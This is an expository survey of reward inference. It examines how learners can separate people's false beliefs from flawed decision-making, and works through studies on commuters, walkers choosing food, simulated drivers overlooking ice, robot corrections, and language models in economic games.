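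A second assumption is that the learner knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. This supplies the ten missing numbers in the example, provided that the learner also knows the person's beliefs and discount factor. It can work out Q for the anchor action, then use the identity

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

to find Q for every other action, and from there the rewards. An economist might assume, for instance, that waiting at the stop has a reward of zero. If the commuter in fact dislikes standing in the rain, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly, but it may conclude that she enjoys walking. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is far from harmless, and the quality of the fit gives no sign that it is wrong.

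Researchers can also reverse the problem by inferring the beliefs of people whose goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust mention research by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players. The state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward known and some restrictions on the form of beliefs, the players' choices reveal how they think each serve affects their chances of winning. Reddy and colleagues similarly estimated people's false beliefs from tasks with known goals. Both groups also had to assume how people choose.

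How much this method reveals depends on which variables determine the known reward. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks whether an observer could recover a person's beliefs about the dynamics from their best action under every possible reward function. The observer cannot do so if rewards depend only on the current state and the action.

An example with two rooms shows why. Suppose two people, each with a discount factor of 0.8, can take one of two actions in either room. The numbers below are the probabilities each person assigns to being in room 1 at the next step.

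| | Room 1, first action | Room 1, second action | Room 2, first action | Room 2, second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second person | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The second person thinks the choice of action has more influence on where they end up. In room 1, they think it shifts the chance by 50 percentage points, while the first person thinks the shift is 40. But the second person's beliefs also imply that which room they are in matters exactly 0.8 times as much as it does for the first. These differences cancel, so the two people make the same choices under every reward function of this kind.

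If the reward depends on where the action leads, the cancellation fails. Batra proves that choices then determine the person's beliefs about every state that offers at least two actions. The tennis reward depends on the outcome in this way, because it is given for winning, but it is a single reward function and the theorem requires many. That is one reason the tennis study needed further restrictions. The theorem also assumes that people always choose the best action, so although it separates beliefs from values, it does not show whether either can be separated from a fault in choosing.

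Even someone who chooses perfectly, for a known goal, may have beliefs that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that picks one of two treatments and knows exactly how each affects patients in its usual setting. They construct two internal models that match completely on those effects but differ for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the rates are 80 and 40 per cent. An observer who had watched the system only in its usual setting could not predict which treatment it would choose for these patients. The paper also derives limits on what such a system could believe, and in other cases those limits are tight enough to rule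 out some of its choices.

### Observing the same person elsewhere

The remaining way to break the tie is to observe behaviour in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to fix the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, if their dynamics or discount factors differ sufficiently. The learner uses the formula above to write the rewards in terms of v for each environment, then sets the two expressions equal because the rewards are the same in both. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values of v.

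In the gym example, two reward functions led to the same behaviour at one discount factor but not at another, so watching a second person with the same tastes and a different discount factor would show which reward function was right. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations can still be solved in principle, but small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards.

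This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Cao and colleagues assume that the person follows the exponential rule with a known β, and that the learner knows the dynamics the person uses to plan. Someone who carries a false belief from one environment to the other violates the second assumption. The learner might notice that no reward function explains both policies, because 40 equations in 20 unknowns usually have no solution when they are based on a wrong model. But the learner could not tell from this whether the map, the discount factor or the decision rule was wrong.

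With more assumptions, changing the situation can help with that question too. Suppose the three commuters who each waited 71 per cent of the time move to a stop that is a 20-minute walk from home instead of a 30-minute one. The one who thinks the bus is unlikely now waits 52 per cent of the time, and the other two wait 60 per cent. To tell those two apart, one could offer a choice between two immediate rewards, one a point better than the other, since the discount factor doesn't affect such a choice. The commuter with a β of 0.6 would take the better reward 65 per cent of the time, and the patient one, whose β is 1, would take it 73 per cent of the time.

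So behaviour can separate these three people, even though one has a false belief and the others differ in how they choose. This works because the learner knows the reward, uses the same exponential rule for everyone, and assumes that each person's belief, β and discount factor stay the same from one task to the next.

### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could infer rewards under weaker assumptions, without a specified bias. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce that person's behaviour.

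They still needed assumptions to get around the impossibility theorem. The first was that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because of the reversed pair, so they added one of two others. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed the person was close to optimal and started with a network trained to plan optimally.

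The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some discounted hyperbolically, some planned only a short way ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the rewards the learner had inferred.

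| Learner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumes people follow the exponential rule | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row supports Armstrong and Mindermann especially clearly, because that learner predicted behaviour well. When the people were optimal, it predicted 72 per cent of their moves in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Yet acting on its inferred rewards was almost worthless, so its predictive accuracy was no evidence that it had correctly divided behaviour into values and planning.

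Learning a planner also helped unevenly. For noisy hyperbolic discounters who did not foresee their own changes of mind, the learner with some known rewards reached 98.5 per cent, against 77.3 per cent for the learner that assumed the exponential rule. For noisy people who were overconfident about their moves, it reached only 79.2 per cent, against 84.1 per cent for the learner that assumed the exponential rule. Shah and colleagues treat overconfidence as a planning bias, but it is a concept mismatch because it is a false belief about the dynamics. The method therefore did best on a fault in the rationality model and gained nothing on this false belief. This is suggestive at most, since assuming the exponential rule already worked fairly well for overconfident people.

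The network was also an imperfect planner. The learner obtained 98.1 per cent of the reward when people were optimal and it had an exact model of them, but only 86.9 per cent with a learned planner and some known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. They used no human data, and they acknowledge that people may well plan differently in different kinds of task. Because their planner combined beliefs with everything else, the study could not show whether a learner can separate beliefs from the rest.

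### Changing the question the person answers

Marklund and Van Roy avoid some of these problems by using people's choices between short clips of behaviour. V now stands for the reward a person expects after a clip ends.

In a simulation, two people want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knows that the walls are solid. The other thinks that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so puts a high value on all the corners. The two make different choices, but the method recovers the same rewards from both sets of choices. When the clips were three squares long and ended in different places, the method needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards.

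The observer learns faster if both clips end in the same state. V is then equal for both and cancels out of the comparison, so the person's beliefs about the future cannot influence the choice. This may be the neatest way to break the tie, because the observer does not have to estimate those beliefs.

But the method doesn't separate the two errors from each other. V depends both on how the person thinks the world works and on how they imagine the robot will act in it. Someone may put a low value on a square because they think a wall blocks the way, or because they expect the robot to make poor use of an open route. Either belief would produce the same low number. The method can still learn values, because that only requires separating them from the mixture of construal and expected planning.

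The method also depends on how people judge the clips, because a false belief that is harmless under one decision rule can mislead the learner under another. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that the method can fail if people have false beliefs about the dynamics and judge each action by the standards of an ideal plan. Their beliefs then affect the comparison at every step, and the learner may mistake them for rewards.

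### Rationality as a condition of interpretation

All of these methods treat rationality as something the learner must either assume or estimate. Two papers from 1974, *Radical Interpretation* by David Lewis and *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* by Donald Davidson, suggest that this framing is wrong. Lewis and Davidson ask how one could work out what a person believes, wants and means without knowing any of the three beforehand, and they answer that an interpreter has to attribute all three together while presuming that the person is largely rational.

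Davidson takes decision theory as a model, and in particular a method devised by Frank Ramsey. Suppose someone would rather win coffee than tea, and we offer her two bets. In the first, she wins coffee if the next bus is late and tea if it is on time. The second swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the bets, and doesn't care about the bus for its own sake, then she must think it equally likely to be late or on time. We can then use these bets to measure her desires, because a prize she values exactly as much as one of them lies halfway between tea and coffee on her scale of value. Once we have that scale, we can use it to measure her other beliefs.

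This procedure separates belief from desire using choices alone. It works because we assume that she weighs prizes by their probability. We do not first measure how well she does this, because without the assumption we could infer nothing from her indifference. Davidson applies similar reasoning to language. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends on what the sentences mean and what she believes, so an interpreter assumes that she is right about most things and works out the meanings from there.

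Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Among other constraints, the interpreter should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does, and that he ought to have given his experience.

On this position, the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct are not rival theories of what a person wants. If we say that someone wants nothing and has a planner that ignores rewards, we are no longer describing her as a person with wants. Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this view. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. But they regard these assumptions as additions to the evidence, while Lewis and Davidson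 regard something similar as part of what it is to attribute beliefs and desires at all.

If Lewis and Davidson are right, nobody could first measure a person's beliefs and then find out independently whether she is at all rational. This counts against the strongest version of the view that the errors are separate. It gives less support to the view that there is only one error, because beliefs and desires remain different parts of the interpretation, and an interpreter can be wrong about just one of them in a particular case.

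The main objection is that the presumption is too general to settle the cases that matter to a learner. The three commuters who wait 71 per cent of the time are all reasonably rational, with sensible wants and understandable beliefs. The presumption doesn't determine whether β is 0.6 or 1, or how steeply a procrastinator discounts the future, so these must still be estimated. Lewis suspected that if two different interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly, philosophers must have missed a constraint. Even if he was right, a learner can't use that constraint until someone finds it.

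The presumption can also support conflicting interpretations. If we try to make Alice's beliefs true, we will say that she knows about the open door and either prefers fast food or chose badly. If we try to make sense of her choices, given that she loves the bakery, we will say that she thinks the door is locked. Lewis's answer is to ask what she ought to believe given her experience. If she has never seen anyone go through the building, a false belief about the door is reasonable. But we can't learn that fact about her past from her three trips. Lewis gives his interpreter all the physical facts about Karl, including facts about his brain and history, so he doesn't claim that an interpreter could succeed with behaviour alone.

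### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from the same people doing three sets of tasks, with payoffs that the researchers control. In the first set, people would choose between immediate rewards with all the facts in front of them, which would give an estimate of β that neither false beliefs nor discounting could affect. Similar choices with delayed rewards would give the discount factor. In the second set, the rewards would depend on where actions led, and the researchers would use people's choices to estimate their beliefs about an unfamiliar environment. The third set would combine new rewards with new routes through that environment, and the researchers would use the earlier estimates to predict people's choices before they made them.

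If the errors are separate, estimates of beliefs from one set and of β and γ from another should predict the third, and do so better than a single model fitted to all the earlier behaviour without separating them. A person's β should also stay roughly the same when the map changes, and their beliefs should stay the same when the prizes change. If each new task required fresh estimates of everything, the division between construal and rationality would do little more than organise the data. If limited attention produces the construal, people's apparent beliefs should instead become more accurate where larger prizes make the details worth noticing.

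Such a study would need a lot of data from each person. Telling a β of 0.6 from a β of 1 in the choice between immediate rewards would take nearly 200 choices, and telling the commuter with the false belief from the other two at the second bus stop would take somewhat more. Researchers could get by with less data if they asked people what they believe, or corrected a belief and watched what changed, but they would then be relying on more than observed behaviour.

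## How far correcting for one error can absorb the other

Telling the two errors apart matters partly because a learner that models only one, and uses it to account for the other, often reproduces what people do but is less reliable at inferring what they want. Such a learner might mistake a driver who hasn't noticed the ice for a careless one, or someone who gives in to temptation for someone who doesn't know the alternatives.

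### One doughnut, three explanations

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting at the same time. In the main example, a hungry person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café but stops on the way to eat at the farther doughnut shop. She could have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut, or kept walking if she wanted to eat at the café.

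She may prefer the branch she chose, she may not know that the nearer one is open, or she may have set out for the café and given in to temptation on the way. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets how steeply she discounts. Suppose k is 1, the doughnut is worth 10 points on arrival and −8 a step later, and the café is worth 2 points on arrival and 10 a step later. The café is three steps beyond the doughnut shop. Ten steps before the shop, she values the doughnut at 0.24 points and the café at 0.81. At the shop's door, she values the doughnut at 6 and the café at 2.5.

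Ignorance alone or temptation alone can explain her route on this visit equally well, but the two explanations imply opposite preferences. A learner that models only ignorance will infer that she likes doughnuts, while one that models only temptation will infer that she would rather have eaten at the café.

The same ambiguity arises when someone takes a longer route to the café. They may have gone that way to avoid being tempted by the doughnut shop. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, they may have set out for it without knowing that, and then settled for the café.

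Evans and colleagues therefore have their learner estimate preferences, beliefs, k and β together, along with whether the person foresees their own changes of mind. They compared its conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker was well informed, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation, or avoided it, as the most plausible.

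In the second experiment, participants had neither piece of information. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut visit in their own words, and 40 explained the detour. In both cases, their three most common types of explanation were also the model's top three: a false belief, a preference and temptation. Temptation ranked below the other two. It explains the doughnut visit only if the café is attractive enough for her to set out for it but not enough to keep her walking, so it fits a narrower range of preferences.

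The third experiment tested the inferred preference itself. Fifty people saw someone visit the doughnut shop twice and reach the café once, by the detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants agreed. A model that left out temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If each of the 50 participants gave one answer, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 14 points, twice the 7 that Evans and colleagues report. People may therefore be evenly divided, although that would still show that many of them don't just count visits. The walker is also a figure on a grid with no real tastes, so agreement with human judgement is the only test of the answer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. *Learning the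 Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that their method assumes the policy stays the same over time, an assumption that would fail if the walker discovered the nearer branch between trips.

### Why tastes and noise could not explain the icy road

The driving simulation by Banerjee and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a learner can do without construals. Their standard IRL learner could not reproduce the behaviour of a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice, even after adjusting its noise, discount factor and an extra reward for ice.

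This seems to contradict the previous section's result that a reward equal to the logarithm of how often someone takes each action fits any policy. The explanation begins with how the simulation determined what the driver noticed. At the start of each drive, the program picked a set of objects for the driver to keep in mind. The probability of each set rose with its score under value-guided construal and with the total bias of its objects. The bias was −10 for each patch of ice, 10 for each cone and 0 for each parked car. With everything else equal, the driver had an even chance of noticing a patch of ice if noticing it improved the plan by 11 points, 10 to offset the bias and 1 to offset the effort.

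The fitted learner tended to avoid the second icy patch, although the driver crossed it about as often as the first. An unrestricted reward could have corrected this. No matter how the driver's plans vary from one drive to the next, a single policy can visit each square as often, on average, as the driver does, and the logarithmic reward reproduces that policy. The learner failed at the second patch because it had to give both patches the same extra reward, so its failure does not show a general limit on what rewards can absorb.

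A more flexible reward would not remove a second difficulty. Suppose a driver overlooks two patches of ice on half of all drives and notices both on the rest, and so crosses either both patches or neither. The best single policy crosses each patch independently with probability 0.5, so it crosses exactly one of them on half of its drives, which the real driver never does. The correct model assigns each observed drive a probability of 0.5 and the single policy assigns it 0.25, so after ten drives the data are about a thousand times more probable under the correct model. No reward can fix this unless the description of the state includes what the driver did earlier. Banerjee and colleagues drew a new construal for every drive, so their learner may have had this problem too, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the misfit it caused.

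A reward that did absorb the driver's inattention would still be misleading. If a road sign warned of the ice, the driver would avoid the ice, but the fitted reward would predict more driving on it.

### Recovering what a driver overlooks

Banerjee and colleagues also tested a learner that models attention directly. It searches for the driver's biases that make the observed drives most probable. To calculate the probability of a drive under a given set of biases, it averages over every construal the driver might have had, giving more weight to the construals those biases make more likely.

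The first test simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver drove each of 25 roads five times. The learner's estimates were close to the true values for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars, which are the most dangerous to overlook.

This is because value-guided construal outweighs the bias when a mistake would make the plan much worse. Suppose noticing a parked car improves a plan by 100 points. A driver with a bias of −50 still gains 49 points by noticing it, after subtracting 1 point for effort, and therefore practically always notices it. A driver with a bias of 50 does too, so their behaviour can't reveal which bias each has. As long as this holds, not knowing the bias does the learner little harm. It would matter if a driver's bias were stronger, or if the learner had to predict behaviour on a road where the parked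 car made less difference to the plan.

The second test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, which the researchers chose because the cars in them interacted a lot. A pre-trained program drove one car while the others followed their recorded paths. On each drive, the program could see only one other vehicle, and its biases depended on how the other vehicles were moving, for example whether they were heading towards it. The learner reliably recovered the biases of 215 such drivers from 12 minutes of driving each, split into 80 nine-second drives.

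These tests show that a learner can measure inattention when it already knows what the driver wants and how the driver chooses, but not that it could distinguish inattention from impatience. All the drivers were simulated, and the learner used the same kind of model that had generated their behaviour. It also assumed that a driver keeps one construal for a whole drive, so it could not represent someone who notices the ice halfway along.

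Economists can estimate wants and attention together using models of *rational inattention*. In these models, which Rawat and Rust describe, learning about the current state has a cost that depends on how much information the person acquires. Researchers look for a reward function and an information cost that make the person's choices optimal. They don't need to know the reward in advance, but they must assume that people allocate their attention well. A driver who ignores ice out of habit, even when it matters, violates that assumption, so researchers using this method would have to attribute the habit to something else.

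### Low rationality as a sign of a missing concept

The opposite substitution occurs when the learner lacks a concept and treats behaviour it can't explain as carelessness. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this deliberately. Its robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, and infers the weights and β together from what people show it. If no weights make a person's behaviour look reasonable, the best-fitting β is low whatever the weights. The robot takes this as a sign that its list of features is inadequate, and can then stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input.

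Larger weights affect behaviour in the same way as a larger β, so Bobu and colleagues require every set of weights to have the same overall size. When β is close to 0, the robot hardly changes its estimate of what the person wants, so a low β absorbs the error from the missing concept by making the robot disregard the evidence.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

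| What people showed the robot | Did it have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β and the correct weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low β for all weights |
| Keep away from the person's body, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low β for all weights from others |
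| Stay close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 together |

The first two rows support the method, and the others show how it can fail. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot had a feature for avoiding the laptop but none for avoiding the person's body, so it confidently inferred a wish to protect the laptop.

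In the last row, the robot had the right feature but people found it hard to demonstrate. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like noise. Clumsiness had a similar effect in the laptop task, where two demonstrations came too close to the laptop. The best-fitting β was about 1 for all 12 demonstrations together and about 100 for a good demonstration on its own.

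Noise can absorb errors that point in different directions, but when they all point the same way, as on Alice's trips, the learner treats them as a preference. A learner that assumes Alice knows every route can fit both β and her preference. After one visit to the bakery and two to the fast-food shop, the best fit is a preference for fast food and a fairly low β of about 0.35. At that value, the learner gives the bakery preference a probability of one in three. After nine trips in the same proportions, β is still 0.35 but the probability falls to one in nine. Setting β to 0 would have kept it at one half, but the data do not favour 0, because her false belief always sends her to the same shop.

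Bobu and colleagues use a faster method when people correct a moving robot by pushing it. It compares each push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the weight given to effort. If |u|² is 10 and would have been 9 for the gentlest push, the difference is 1. If it would have been 4, the difference is 6 and the estimated β is one sixth as large. That much wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot doesn't represent.

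Another 12 people each used two versions of the robot, one that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. They had to bring the cup closer to the table in some tasks and hold it upright in others. The versions performed about equally well when the robot had the relevant feature, but when it lacked that feature, the version that estimated β ended significantly closer to the target on the features the researchers measured. Participants also reported less unintended learning with that version, but they did not report that it understood them better or did more of what they wanted. This is expected, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't help it learn what the person meant.

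The main limitation, which Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method cannot distinguish an error in the list of features from an error in the exponential rule. They also warn that a richer list makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some combination of weights will nearly always explain a single demonstration. Such a combination is less likely to exist when there are many varied demonstrations. A low β is therefore a useful warning that something is wrong with the model, but it doesn't show which part is wrong. A high β doesn't guarantee that the robot has the right concept.

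### When neglecting false beliefs does little harm

How much a neglected false belief matters depends partly on how often it affects what someone does. Suppose Alice prefers the bakery by 2 points and has a β of 1, so she goes there on 88 per cent of trips through open streets and never when the route depends on a building she thinks is locked. If one trip in five depends on that building, she visits the bakery 70 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes she knows every route and has a β of 1 infers that she prefers the bakery, but by only 0.87 points. If it instead knows that the gap is 2 points, it infers a β of 0.43. The learner reverses her preference only when more than 43 per cent of her trips depend on the building.

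In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this pattern. They trained a neural network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. The pedestrians had 24 possible destinations for six kinds of activity, such as eating or studying. Each pedestrian chose an activity and then a place for it that they believed was open. All the places were open, so the only false beliefs were that some had closed.

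The network estimated each pedestrian's desires and beliefs from earlier trips, then combined those estimates with the route so far. Halfway through a trip, its top guess at the destination was right 36 per cent of the time. A version trained without beliefs had an accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's, but one trained without desires did much worse.

This is limited evidence that a learner can safely ignore false beliefs, because no pedestrian had more than five of them about the 24 places, and some had none. The learner could also see part of each belief's effect without representing the belief, since a pedestrian who thinks the library has closed, for example, is already walking somewhere else.

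The network was also poor at detecting the false beliefs that did exist. It scored about 0.39 on a measure that combines how many it found with how often it was right, where 1 is perfect. Doering and colleagues repeated the training with additional cases in which pedestrians thought that up to half the places were closed. The score rose to 0.52, and telling the network that a pedestrian thought everything was open changed its predictions roughly twice as much as before. Beliefs therefore seem to matter more when more of them are false, though the comparison with a belief-free version comes from the setting where false beliefs were rare.

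Prediction is also an easier test than inferring values. The researchers gave the network each pedestrian's true desires as training labels, so it didn't have to infer from behaviour alone whether someone avoided the library because they disliked it or because they thought it had closed. A network that doesn't represent beliefs also has no direct way to predict what a pedestrian would do on hearing that a place had closed. Even the full network predicted this poorly. In the simulator, nobody goes to a place they think is closed, but when the researchers changed the full network's estimate so that a pedestrian believed their destination was closed, the probability of going there fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones.

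### Detailed flaws and a game that everyone understands

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take the opposite approach. They model rationality in detail but don't allow for false beliefs. They had three language models play games against a scripted partner, and inferred the weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated β, the discount factor, how often the model chose based on the current round alone, its tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it chose at random.

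They also instructed the models to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment, so that they could compare the inferred preferences with the instructed ones. Fitting preferences and decision flaws together predicted new choices better than fitting only the preferences while assuming nearly perfect play, or fitting only the flaws while assuming the instructed priorities. So in these games, fitting only the preferences or only the flaws could not fully make up for wrong assumptions about the other.

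However, Abels and colleagues calculated the value of each action using the true rules and the partner's actual strategy. The prompts disclosed both, but a language model can misunderstand a prompt. Their method could mistake such a misunderstanding for a flaw or preference that would produce the same actions.

Suppose a model and a partner play a game in which each token a player contributes to a common fund returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. The partner copies what the model did in the previous round. A selfish model that recognizes this will contribute, because losing 0.4 tokens now brings 0.8 in the next round. A selfish model that doesn't recognize the copying rule will contribute nothing, as will one that recognizes the rule but considers only the current round. A method that estimates short-sightedness can therefore mistake the false belief for short-sightedness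 and still infer the model's preferences correctly.

In another game, both players risk losing the tokens they keep if their combined contributions are too low. Suppose they must contribute 8 tokens in total to avoid a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, and the partner always gives 5. A selfish model that understands this gives 3 of its 10 tokens and keeps 7. If it wrongly expects the partner to give nothing, it gives 8 and keeps 2, which is still better than keeping all 10 with a 90 per cent chance of losing them. Assuming that the model considers only the current round doesn't explain the extra 5 tokens. But contributions in this game also help the environment, so the learner may conclude that the selfish model cares about the environment.

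Abels and colleagues warn that in games with unknown or adaptive partners, inaccurate expectations could be mistaken for preferences. They add that fitting everything together does not guarantee that preferences can be uniquely separated from decision-making.

One of their results could be an example of the problem. When they told the models to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on the environment averaged 0.88 and 0.99 in the two games above, where 1 is a perfect match. In a third game, where players draw on a shared resource that regrows but collapses if they take too much, the weight averaged 0.42. The models may have put less weight on the environment in that game, or they may have misjudged how their actions would affect the resource. It would help to ask them, before they choose, how much of the resource each action would leave.

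## Whether the remedy depends on the diagnosis

The third disagreement between the views is about what to do when a learner has misread someone. If the errors are separate, a person with a false belief needs information, while a person who chooses badly needs a learner with a better model of how they choose. If both errors come down to a wrong model of behaviour, anything that makes the model fit better should help, and nobody has to work out why it was wrong. If limited attention produces the construal, the best remedy may be to make the neglected detail easier to notice, perhaps by having a car sound a warning when the driver pulls out in front of someone.

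### Four wrong diagnoses

A learner that mistakes a false belief for a preference will try to satisfy a preference the person doesn't have. Suppose an assistant has watched Alice's three trips, assumes that she knows every route, and starts ordering her coffee from the fast-food shop, even though its own map shows a way into the bakery, where it could get the coffee she likes. Alice then stops walking past the building, so she is less likely to discover that the door is open. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, and a robot learns that they like long routes. If they never let the robot try the shortcut, nothing will correct the mistake.

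If the learner instead mistakes the false belief for noise, it gives less weight to everything Alice does. Lowering β from 1 to 0.35, the value that best fits her three trips, weakens the evidence from her bakery visit from odds of 7.4:1 to 2:1, even though that visit wasn't careless. The assistant may then watch more trips to average out the noise, but this won't help, because the same belief sends her to the same shop each time. This mistake is usually milder than the first, since an unsure assistant has more reason to ask before it orders. But it has no reason to mention the door, so she keeps missing the bakery.

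A learner that mistakes a bias for missing information will explain what the person already knows. It might remind someone who has put off writing a paper about the deadline, and perhaps explain what will happen if they miss it. This wastes their time, but the greater harm comes if they still don't start. Because the learner is now sure the person understands the situation, it can no longer attribute the delay to ignorance. It may conclude that they don't care about the paper, and stop helping them with it.

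The fourth mistake is to dismiss a real value as irrational because it rests on a distinction the learner lacks. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) describes a woman called Norma who cooks her vegetables in olive oil. She thinks they taste better in butter, but she is a vegan and believes that eating animal products is immoral. Suppose she has a kitchen robot that represents taste and price but not whether food comes from an animal. It will see her repeatedly pick the option she enjoys less, treat this as an error, and use butter. In the example, Norma is also forgetful and would attribute the better taste to fresher vegetables. She would therefore rate the meals higher, and the robot would become more confident that it was right to overrule her.

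### Telling Alice about the door

An easy way to distinguish some of these cases is to give the person the missing information and see what changes. Suppose the assistant tells Alice that the building is open, then watches where she goes the next time the only way to the bakery is through it. If she prefers the bakery and hadn't known the building was open, she now goes to the bakery with probability 0.88. If she prefers fast food, the probability is 0.12. A single visit to the bakery therefore favours the first explanation by 7.4 to 1.

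How much the learner gains also depends on how it interpreted the three earlier trips. The table continues the calculation from those trips and shows the probability each learner assigns to Alice preferring the bakery.

| Learner | Before telling her | If she then goes to the bakery | If she then goes to the fast-food shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she always knew | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Allowed an even chance that she did not | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

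The first learner ends up undecided even when Alice goes straight to the bakery, because it gives equal weight to her two visits to each shop. The second does better because it can treat the earlier trips as made before she knew about the door. A learner that assumes a fixed policy, like the earlier methods that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* lists, cannot properly use a test meant to change what the person does.

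A visit to the fast-food shop is harder to interpret. Suppose Alice prefers the bakery by 2 points when she is at home, but the smell of frying adds 4 points to the fast-food shop's appeal once she is nearby. She then favours fast food by 2 points and goes to the bakery with probability 0.12, exactly as someone who really prefers fast food by 2 points would. Watching more of these trips will not help the learner tell whether Alice really prefers fast food or is tempted by the smell.

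To separate these two explanations, the learner has to have her choose at a different time. If she orders the night before, the smell can't affect her. She will then order from the bakery with probability 0.88 if she was only giving in to temptation, but with probability 0.12 if she prefers fast food.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger compared people's advance and immediate choices in two home grocery delivery programmes and found that they differed substantially. When offered the chance to commit to their advance choices, about half of the people took it. Accepting suggests that a person regards the later choice as a lapse, as does the detour around a doughnut shop that Evans and colleagues describe. Refusing is weak evidence that the person does not regard it as a lapse. People whose choices were more inconsistent were less likely to commit, which suggests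 that those with the least self-control are also less aware of the problem.

A learner could also measure the bias separately. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, in *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, used two questions with real payoffs to measure how strongly shoppers favour the present, and the answers strongly predicted the food they chose. With a similar measure for Alice, the learner could find out how likely she is to give in to temptation, without relying on her coffee trips. Neither method would reveal a bias that also affects her the night before, such as a habit of ordering from the same place.

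### Changing beliefs while the goal stays fixed

The test assumes that people's choices respond to what they believe about the situation. Shaheen and colleagues checked this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them students. Participants all had the same goal, which was to plan a route that would get a cartoon elf called Elfie across a grid with cliffs to a cookie without a fall. Some saw maps of dry grass and others saw ice. Each participant then read one of two randomly assigned texts, which said either that the ground was stable and the cliff edges were safe, or that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not revise their beliefs by watching her slip or succeed.

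Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again. The researchers scored the feedback by how much closer it came to the best routes for slippery ground than to the best routes for stable ground.

To estimate how much of the text's effect on feedback passed through belief, they multiplied the text's effect on rated risk by the change in feedback associated with each unit of rated risk. For people who saw grass, these figures were −1.326 and 0.448. The effects below are in standard deviations of the feedback score, and negative values mean the reassuring text moved feedback towards routes for stable ground.

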